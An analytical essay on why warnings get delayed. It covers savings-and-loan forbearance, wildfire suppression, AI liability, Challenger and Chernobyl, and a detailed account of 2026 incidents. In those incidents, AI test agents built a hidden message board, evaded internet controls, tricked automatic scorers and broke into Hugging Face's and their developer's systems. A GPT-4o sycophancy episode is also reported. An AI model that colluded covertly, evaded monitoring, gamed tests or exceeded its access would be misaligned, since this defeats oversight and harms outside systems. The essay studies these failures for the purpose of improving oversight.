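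This shows that the government lost its bet, but not that the bet was foolish when it was made. Interest rates did fall after 1982, as regulators had hoped, but the odds were poor from the start. When rates fall, homeowners refinance their mortgages, so thrifts gain less than they would lose from an equal rise. The government also bore the losses of thrifts that got worse, while private owners kept most of the gains at those that recovered.

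Kane and Yu tested whether waiting still made sense later in the decade. They estimated the market value of every insured thrift from 1985 to 1989 and found that between 23% and 37% were insolvent. Waiting up to a year to deal with them would have gained money about as often as it lost money. The policy as a whole was costly because regulators repeatedly chose to keep waiting. Over four years, thrifts recovered 747 times, but there were also 685 new insolvencies.

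Two other economists, George Benston and Mike Carhill, used the same financial reports and concluded that forbearance had saved taxpayers money, because many troubled thrifts did not take wild risks. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cost. A private investor who propped up an insolvent firm would demand a share of any recovery. Kane and Yu count the 20% a year that such an investor might expect as a cost of forbearance, and the recoveries of 1985 to 1989 were too small to cover it. Forbearance looks less expensive to someone who thinks the government should not count a return it never planned to collect.

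The Congressional Budget Office (1992) expected the savings and loan crisis to cost about $215 billion in 1990 dollars. It eventually cost closer to $150 billion, and taxpayers paid most of that. Much of the cost came from the interest-rate shock itself, and regulators could not have avoided that part by acting at once.

### Why regulators wait

*Reforming Deposit Insurance* (1990), a history in the Richmond Federal Reserve's *Economic Review*, argues that badly designed incentives encouraged both regulators and thrift managers to delay. The managers' incentive is the gamble described above. The regulators' incentive is less obvious, since they had no shares in the thrifts.

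Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, argued that Congress and the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation were supposed to act for taxpayers but used their discretion short-sightedly. In 1989 he developed this argument by treating regulators as agents with their own interests. An official who closes a hundred thrifts has to explain the losses this year and face the owners' friends in Congress, while one who waits may have left before the losses appear. Taxpayers would find it hard to tell whether an official who waits is being cautious or self-interested, because he would say that the thrifts need time in either case.

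But regulators could not have closed all the insolvent thrifts in the early 1980s. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that FSLIC lacked the money and that neither the president nor Congress was willing to provide it. Kane had estimated the hidden losses at more than $100 billion as early as 1982. The forbearance was therefore partly a decision by elected politicians. A braver regulator could have embarrassed them but had no power to overrule them.

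Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor (1993) modeled a bank regulator who worries about his career. The public can't observe how well he monitors banks, so it judges him by what happens to them. He delays closing a failing bank to protect his reputation, because the public would take the closure as a sign that he had monitored it badly. In this model, this forbearance is never the best policy for society.

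Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, reached a different answer by assuming a regulator who cares only about the public good. In their model, depositors have no insurance and can't judge banks themselves, so they rely on the regulator to keep out bad ones. If one bank fails, depositors lose confidence in all the banks the regulator licensed and may withdraw their money from sound ones.

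Morrison and White find that secret forbearance, in which a regulator supports a bad bank without telling the public, can be the best policy only for regulators of middling reputation. Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank only if they think it at least 70% likely to be sound, and news of one closure lowers their estimate by ten points. A regulator whose banks start at 95% can close a bad one openly, because confidence in the others falls only to 85%. If his banks start at 75%, closing one openly starts a run on the rest, so he may do better to support it in secret. The worst regulators are so poor at choosing banks that the system isn't worth saving. Secret forbearance also makes people who expect it less willing to deposit in the first place.

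They illustrate this with Britain. In 2007 the Bank of England announced emergency funding for the bank Northern Rock, whose customers then queued to withdraw their savings. Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, later received secret loans and suffered no such run. The comparison fits the model but doesn't test it, since the banks and their circumstances differed in many ways.

The argument for secrecy in banking applies poorly to AI safety. A bank run can destroy a sound bank, so secrecy prevents damage that the public's reaction would cause. If customers abandon a model because of a fault, they may be overreacting, but they don't make the fault worse.

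### Taking the decision away from the regulator

Congress responded to the crisis with a 1991 law that introduced *prompt corrective action*, which ties what a regulator must do to a bank's measured capital. A bank whose capital falls below 4% of its assets must submit a plan to rebuild it and faces limits on growth. If tangible capital falls to 2%, the regulator must normally close the bank or take control within 90 days. The aim is to act while the owners still have money to lose, before gambling becomes attractive, and to relieve officials of a decision they have reasons to postpone.

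Banks held more capital through the 1990s, but the economy was also growing, so it is uncertain how much the rule contributed. The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test, and in 2011 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the results. It found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to assets, those losses were about as large as losses at failed banks that had not gone through it. The comparison leaves out banks that raised capital in time to avoid failing, the ones the rule would have helped most. But it suggests that regulators acted too late to reduce losses at the banks that did fail.

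A likely reason is that reported capital falls only after a bank admits its losses. Kane and Yu wanted regulators to use market values instead because thrifts had looked solvent on paper long after they had become insolvent.

Congress had restricted what regulators could do about a bank's low capital figure, but regulators could still influence the figure itself. IndyMac, a large Californian thrift, failed in July 2008 and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general found that its regulator had let it count $18 million received in May as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper for one more quarter.

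A law could tie AI companies' duties to measurements in the same way, for example by requiring a pause after a set number of agents escape their test environments. The same difficulty would be worse here, because there is less agreement on what counts as an escape than accountants have on what counts as capital. A company could classify an escape as a minor configuration error.

### Do small shocks prevent large ones?

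In *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011), a *Foreign Affairs* essay published during the Arab Spring, Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth made the much broader claim that suppressing ordinary fluctuations in politics or finance makes a system look calm while it becomes fragile. Those fluctuations also carry information, so without them analysts can't tell how close the system is to breaking. Taleb repeated the argument in a 2014 interview with The Global Observatory, *Risk and Robustness*, using forest fires as an example: "You don't avoid having big fires by avoiding small fires."

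Foresters have long known that putting out small fires can make later ones worse, because it leaves dead wood that would otherwise have burned. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate effect that doesn't depend on fuel building up. Firefighters can easily put out mild fires but can do little about the most intense ones, so the most intense fires make up a disproportionate share of those people experience.

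They simulated the same fires under several policies, from no firefighting to the maximum effort possible. Each fire started afresh, unaffected by earlier ones. With maximum effort, the share of each fire that burned severely more than doubled. Average severity rose by as much as 102 years of a drying climate would have raised it without firefighting. Burned area also became more concentrated and grew faster:

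| | No firefighting | Maximum firefighting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Time for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years |
| Time for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 years | 19 years |

A policy of fighting intense fires harder than mild ones cut the severely burned share by about 15%, though Kreider and colleagues accept that this approach won't always be safe or possible.

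Maximum firefighting effort reduced the total area burned, so these numbers do not mean that firefighting caused more destruction overall. Burned area doubled faster partly because it started from a much lower level. The severity result can also arise without any additional severe fires. If 95 of 100 fires are mild and firefighters put out 90 of those, the share of severe fires rises from 5% to 50%, but there are still only five of them.

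*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, another simulation, found that firefighting can also reduce large fires. In the Mediterranean landscape it modelled, strong active firefighting reduced the burned area by up to about 89%, and large fires accounted for a smaller share of that area. A weaker strategy that relied on favourable opportunities reduced the burned area by only about 10%. Whether stopping small fires makes large ones worse therefore depends on the landscape and on how well firefighters can deal with the large ones.

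The fuel part of the analogy fits AI companies least well. Unburned dead wood accumulates from one summer to the next, but a hidden software fault needn't grow and may disappear when the company retires the model. The fault becomes more dangerous only if the faulty system's reach grows.

The selection effect applies better to AI, but as a reason for caution about incident statistics. If companies quietly fix minor incidents but can't hide major ones, the public record will consist mostly of major ones, and AI will look more prone to disaster than it is.

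Taleb and Blyth's point about information also applies here, but it doesn't follow that companies should let small failures happen. A small forest fire clears dead wood, which a written report can't do, but an AI company that stops a small failure and records the cause still learns most of what the failure could have taught it.

### Who would absorb an AI company's losses?

Deposit insurance has no exact equivalent in AI, and a company whose product fails its customers loses business. The closest parallel is limited liability, under which a company's owners can lose what they invested but no more. Suppose a shortcut gains a company 10 and has a 2% chance of causing harm of 1,000 to the public. The expected harm is 20, so society is better off without it. What the company stands to lose depends on how much it has:

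| What the company is worth | Its expected loss from the shortcut | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | No |
| 100 | 2 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.4 | Yes |

As with the thrifts, the incentive to take risks is worst for a company close to bankruptcy. Rich AI companies have a lot to lose from ordinary accidents, so limited liability should mainly distort their decisions about catastrophes that would cost more than the company is worth. The distortion would be greater if investors lost confidence and a developer had to gamble on one last model to survive. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help, as long as the insurer could pay claims and monitored the developers.

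In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance the industry's data centres. She soon retracted the remark, and Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and said that if one company failed, others would take its place. Such a guarantee would cover loans, not harm done by models, so it would affect safety indirectly. Lenders who expected the government to repay them would have as little reason to watch the company as insured savers had to watch a thrift.

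People may still expect a government to rescue companies after it has said it won't. Morrison and White describe the rescue of an Ohio deposit fund that the state had never guaranteed. Kane argued that the public held the state responsible because its regulators had failed. Savers in that fund were right to expect help. Sacks's argument offers some reassurance, since a government has less reason to rescue a company it can easily do without.

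There is little direct evidence that AI developers take more risk because they expect others to pay for failures. No study of AI developers is comparable to DeGennaro and Thomson's, and one would be difficult to produce without knowing what failures cost and who paid.

A company can reduce moral hazard internally by making teams pay for their failures, but this gives teams a reason to hide them. In the opening example, a team that must pay 80 for each failure it reports saves 80 by keeping quiet. If the company discovers one in four hidden failures, reporting is cheaper only if the penalty for hiding is more than 320. The company could instead forgive part of the cost when a team reports its own failure. It can forgive up to 37.5%, which leaves the team paying 50, before the shortcut becomes worth taking again. A penalty of just over 200 is then enough to make reporting cheaper.

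## The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 and the warnings before them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Few AI failures have such a full public record of what staff saw beforehand. Reporters have read employees' emails, and OpenAI has published a dated history of the alerts it received. These sources show where many of the warnings went and make it possible to judge roughly whether a better response would have prevented the attack.

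### From the emails to the attack

The best-known warnings are the two employees' emails, which executives answered by pointing to the release schedule. According to DT Next, an Indian newspaper that carried the New York Times investigation at length, the employees thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their capabilities.

Times reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the employees sent them. Only the workers' accounts support the claim that OpenAI added no security afterwards. The Times dates the emails only to "months before" the attack and doesn't say which executives replied. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article disclosed.

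OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' part in the incident to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in a package service, an internal OpenAI store of software that agents could download. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI had switched off both internet access and contact between agents in many of these training environments.

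Over the next eight weeks, OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble at least four times. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage still didn't know the board existed |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity on the internal network, which responders traced to agents using the board during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
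| 5 July | A break-in that had given agents administrator control of the package service | Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity under internal credentials | Staff stopped the tests and investigated |

The repairs in early July also wiped the message board as a side effect. By 8 July the agents had built a new one and were online again. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

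Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left elsewhere, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement a day later.

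By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### What the investigators examined

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used the message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn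 how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The investigators read about 1,300 records of agents' work, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They could therefore explain what the agents did but could not judge whether anyone at OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

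OpenAI's account covers more of the causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The agents seldom gave up. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around the limits of their environment, which may have taught them to do it again. OpenAI also ran the test without many of the protections it gives customers, to measure everything the models could do. In a later experiment, using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions made attacks on infrastructure rarer, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more.

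Neither investigation established what the emails achieved. The outside investigation did not cover management. OpenAI's technical report focused on technical lessons, and the company was still separately reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents.

### The pauses and the shelved release

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

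OpenAI also now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff had to find a reason to stop the test. The new rule would make pausing the default for a similar test, if its alert were rated severe enough.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the new internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. A review then found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. By 25 September, the company had announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

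Three days later, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reports it had planned to release in October. According to DT Next, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the security concerns that led to the decision. The warning worked, since executives acted on it before the model reached the public. But the decision came after two months of public scrutiny, and state investigators had already told OpenAI to preserve documents, so it is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a similar concern without that pressure.

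### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's rivals had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. Google confirmed in September that it had an incident in May. An incident in Australia on 18 June involved the online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system.

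| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board and internet access in training | From 12 May | Late May | August | Partly on 5–6 July; service removed after 20 July |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Tests stopped 19–20 July; model shut down by 25 July |
| OpenAI: agents probing US government websites | Summer | Unclear | By 25 September | Wider pause in September |
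| OpenAI: agent getting past new internet controls | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Run stopped; wider pause |
| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | Unclear | 30 July | External cyber tests halted, announced 31 August |
| Google: May incident | May | Unclear | September | Unclear |
| Meta: real systems hacked during tests | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August | Unclear |
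| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Government told 10 September | Unclear |

A late announcement can mean a company found an incident late, or that it found it early and kept quiet. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the break-in began and announced it the next day, so nearly all of the delay was in finding it. By contrast, an internal team saw the May internet access within days, but OpenAI didn't tell the public until August.

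The two delays call for different remedies. Better monitoring would have shortened the first, but a duty to report incidents would have done little, since a company can't report what it doesn't know. Such a duty might have shortened the second, but only if it covered models in training. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that took most of the actions in July, which OpenAI never meant to release.

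The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. The reason for the delay depends on when the developer discovered the incident, and that date is missing. If the developer discovered it on 9 September, it reported promptly but its monitoring was poor. If it knew in June, it left the government uninformed for nearly three months about a danger to a government system. DT Next describes the attacks at Google, Meta and Anthropic as happening without the companies' knowledge, which suggests they discovered the attacks late, but it doesn't establish when each company found out.

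### Would acting on the emails have prevented the attack?

The emails included requests for roughly the kind of monitoring that was missing. Before July, OpenAI had invested in software that reads models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it did not run that software on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

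That is the best evidence that the emails could have made a difference, but by late August OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from studying the attack, so an earlier version might have missed more. An alert also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, and when responders received one on 27 June, they traced it to agents using the message board and let the test run.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the staff's response to an alarm matters. Suppose that if the executives had ordered more monitoring, there was a 70% chance it would have covered this test by July. If it did, there was an 80% chance of an alarm in time, and then a 50% chance that staff would stop the test and keep it stopped. The chance of preventing the attack is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28%. A monitor that never missed anything would raise it to 35%. With the original monitor, a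 rule that made staff stop the test and keep it stopped nine times out of ten would raise it to about 50%.

Better monitoring in the spring might also have made the agents less likely to rebuild the message board in July. Those agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was running. If the company had understood in late May what its agents were doing, it could have closed the board and retrained them. Stopping one test would not have been enough. Staff would have had to recognize that a few odd notes in a software store were a serious problem, at a time when no outside company had reported an attack.

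Better information would most plausibly have changed the outcome at the restart on 7 July. An internal team had known about the board since late May, and responders had linked it to the cybersecurity test on 27 June. But the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of it when they dealt with the outage in July. They treated the outage as a break-in to repair, and the test resumed two days later. If they had known that agents in separate tests were working together, they would have had a strong reason to wait. The attack began four days after the restart, so a week's delay would have prevented it from happening when it did. Without other changes, though, the agents might have attacked later.

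In describing its own mistake, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in its blog post of the same day. Constantin's headline refers to signals that could have *prevented* the breach. That is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in either document, because an earlier response might still have failed.

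The September incident is a reason to doubt any single fix. By then OpenAI had added monitoring, tighter internet controls and rules for stopping tests, but an agent still got online.

### Would a warning from another company have helped?

Anthropic's incidents began in April and Google's happened in May, so either company could have warned OpenAI before July if it had discovered its own incidents by then, which is uncertain. OpenAI also had more specific evidence of its own by late May. Its staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to their own agents, so a warning about another company's agents might not have led them to stop it.

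A public report from Anthropic might still have changed how responders read that alert. On 27 June the message board could be mistaken for a strange way of completing a task. If responders had known that another company's agents had recently broken into three real organisations, they might have seen it as preparation for an attack. OpenAI's leaders might also have asked their teams about similar sightings, which would have given the team that saw the board in May an obvious reason to report it.

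The weeks after the attack offer some support for the idea that earlier disclosure by another company could have helped, but nothing published so far shows that it would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI something to compare its own evidence with, and the two companies identified the connection within four days. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches nine days after OpenAI did. Disclosure may have led other companies to search their records, although Anthropic could have been searching already.

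### Suppressed or neglected?

The fuller account of the emails still suggests neglect rather than suppression. Nobody has shown that the executives hid the messages or punished the senders. It would be suppression if they had kept the concern from the board's safety committee, but there is no public account of what the committee knew.

The other warnings were not clearly suppressed either. On 27 June, on-call staff assessed an alert and made a decision, which OpenAI recorded without giving a detailed reason. In late May, a team saw something odd, but its significance never became clear to the people who needed to know. Nothing suggests that a manager held the information back, though the late May observation still counts as a blocked warning in the waiting-time model.

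The Hugging Face attack is therefore evidence that a company can collect several true warnings and still fail because nobody puts them together, or because people with authority think the schedule matters more. It is a poor example of an AI disaster caused by a cover-up.

The two employees told the Times that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly. The security firm Hacktron had a similar experience in July, when it told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

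In September the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. The report sat in OpenAI's official programme for such reports until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. A researcher without those contacts might have waited much longer.

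Concerns about security predate the tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* draws on the same five unnamed sources as the earlier account of warnings to the board. It adds that some staff thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One of the sources said the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. If staff did raise the problem before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, that reassignment came more than three and a half years later. Some of those engineers may have worked on weaknesses nobody had warned about, so the gap isn't an exact measure of delay.

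OpenAI disputes that it ignored people. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers found. He also accepted that it needed "to move faster". Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI was one of the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in protecting itself. Neither reply explains why executives turned down the two employees' request.

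### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years, during which he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He resigned after the October dismissals. OpenAI did not link those dismissals to the Hugging Face attack in its statement to Forlini for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

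In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment," or releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wanted AI companies to work more like the nuclear power and aviation industries, where several independent protections keep one mistake from becoming a disaster. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him saying that OpenAI's approach begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

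Robinson's criticism fits the events of July quite well. OpenAI extended its monitoring to these tests only after they had led to an attack, and changed its rules on alerts only after staff had let a dangerous test continue. The criticism fits less well in that the model behind the attack was never meant for release, so the problem can't have come from releasing it too early. His argument needs to cover training and testing as well as launches.

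He also cited a later failure in which an automatic shutdown, which OpenAI had added as a remedy, did not stop a rogue agent (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). This failure supports his case for several protections.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. Robinson could answer that the company withheld that model only after earlier ones had caused trouble, and we can't tell from the public record whether it would have done so otherwise. His criticism also concerns the company's speed and confidence, so it could be right even if nobody concealed a warning.

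### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI corrected an earlier mistake much faster. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), is less clear-cut than the common claim that testers warned the company about the flattery and were overruled. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some disliked its change in tone, but they had not explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its checks before release. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the unease of a few testers,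 which it later called the wrong decision.

The testers' doubts reached the people who decided on the release, so this was not suppression. Calling it neglect is fair but a little harsh, since the decision makers weighed a vague warning against other evidence. They may have given too much weight to the user trial, which measured whether users enjoyed the model's answers. That is a poor check for flattery, because people tend to like it.

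The correction took only days, mainly because users could see the fault. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many complained publicly as soon as the model changed. No manager could have blocked those complaints. OpenAI could also restore the previous version without repairing anything. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, only OpenAI's staff could see what the agents were writing to each other, and nobody outside could complain until the agents had attacked another company.

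OpenAI responded by promising to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. This addressed the problem of the testers, who had an impression but no measurement to support it. It did not address the concern the two employees had raised by email about how the company ran its tests.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated tools and investigators identified a ChatGPT account being used in connection with violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no evidence of a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge,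 British Columbia.

Later that month, OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. It said it had since made its rules for contacting the police more flexible and would have reported the account under the new rules. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban, which the company found only after police named the shooter. The ban, OpenAI's only corrective step in June, had therefore not kept the shooter off ChatGPT.

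This case comes closer to withholding a warning than the emails or the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's leaders knew of the concern and kept it from the police, who were best placed to act on it. But they applied a general threshold for such reports, and OpenAI has given its reason publicly, so the decision resembles filtering. It isn't clear what an employee who disagreed with the leaders could have done. If there was no way to appeal, the decision counts as suppression in the sense used here, even if everyone acted in good faith.

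It is uncertain whether an alert would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have seemed to repeat what they already knew, or it might have told them that the danger now extended to other people. They would have had eight months to act on it, compared with the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the attack on Hugging Face.

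## What accidents and reporting data in other industries show

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine only part of what happened at OpenAI. Governments investigating some older disasters had the power to summon witnesses and open archives. For two of these disasters, the records show what happened to a warning between the test that produced it and the accident. Researchers have also compared groups of companies, airlines and hospital wards to see whether those that hear more bad news suffer less harm.

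### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. A presidential commission led by William Rogers reported in June that engineers had known about the fault for years. A test in 1977 had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of tightening. The second shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with a damaged O-ring. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that a failure could cost lives.

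On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked their evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The Marshall managers didn't mention the objection to the more senior officials who controlled the launch. The Rogers Commission thought those officials would very probably have called it off if they had known all the facts, and it criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems internally.

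The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying the same records and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed safety rules. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Each time a booster came back with damage, engineers acknowledged the risk, analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and formally accepted the risk. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight, a process Vaughan called normalization of deviance. Marshall and Thiokol disclosed the damage in reviews before flights and in a briefing to NASA headquarters in August 1985, though the reports became shorter and less alarming on the way up.

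The two accounts differ most about the evening before the launch. Vaughan points out that NASA's rules didn't require the Marshall managers to pass on an objection that the contractor had withdrawn. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing against the launch after the call. He testified that the managers said they would pass on his comments in an advisory capacity, but the senior officials never heard them. NASA had Thiokol's written reasons for launching, but the engineers had no way to appeal. This therefore counts as suppression in the sense used here, even if the managers sincerely thought the matter was settled.

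The warning was also weaker than it could have been. When engineers looked for a link between cold and damage, they compared only the flights that had come back damaged. Those seven flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
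| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The engineers had made the mistake of studying only failures, and it cost them their best argument. Challenger launched at about 36°F.

The shuttle first flew with a safe joint in September 1988, eleven years after the test that exposed the fault. The withheld objection accounts for one night of that delay. Passing it on would probably have saved the crew, but the shuttle would have kept flying with a dangerous joint unless the dispute had persuaded headquarters to ground it. Vaughan's explanation accounts for far more of the eleven years, and most of what she describes is neglect.

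### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 had a defect in its emergency shutdown system. Operators stop a nuclear reaction by lowering rods into the core to absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. Most of Chernobyl's rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, above 1.25 metres of water. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to lower fully.

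Engineers measured this effect in December 1983, during the first tests of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. According to Chornobyl NPP's page *Reasons and scale of the accident*, plans to upgrade such reactors existed, but the work went very slowly or never happened. The chief designer had told other plants about the effect, but many specialists apparently believed the conditions that made it dangerous would never occur.

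The operators were even less well informed. After an accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975, the authorities set a minimum for the operating reactivity margin, which measures how much absorbing power the rods in the core still provide. Below the equivalent of 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. When the margin was low, most rods were raised, and shutting down from that position was most dangerous. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl understood the limits only as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. The margin was also hard to monitor, because the equipment that calculated it took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 metres from the control desk. On the night of the accident, the margin fell well below 15.

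The first international report on Chernobyl, in 1986, relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators for breaking rules. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety revised that report in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), using new evidence that included reports by two Soviet committees. The revision's foreword lists the lack of feedback from operating experience, poor communication between designers, operators and regulators, and unclear responsibility as critical factors. The reactor's design documents had stated that extra steam in the core would slow the reaction in normal operation, but at the time of the accident it sped the reaction up.

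Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that ended in the explosion and went to prison for his part, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report was wrong about how the cooling water behaved. He had an interest in shifting blame to the reactor's design. The dispute doesn't affect the evidence that engineers had recorded the defect in the rods 28 months before the accident.

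Chernobyl supports the delay claim better than Challenger does. If anyone had explained the danger to the operators, they could have avoided it immediately by keeping more rods in the core. The Soviet government routinely suppressed information about reactor accidents, but the agency's foreword describes a lack of feedback and doesn't identify anyone who ordered silence about the rods. The designers had the information but were slow to act on it.

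### Internal reports and later lawsuits

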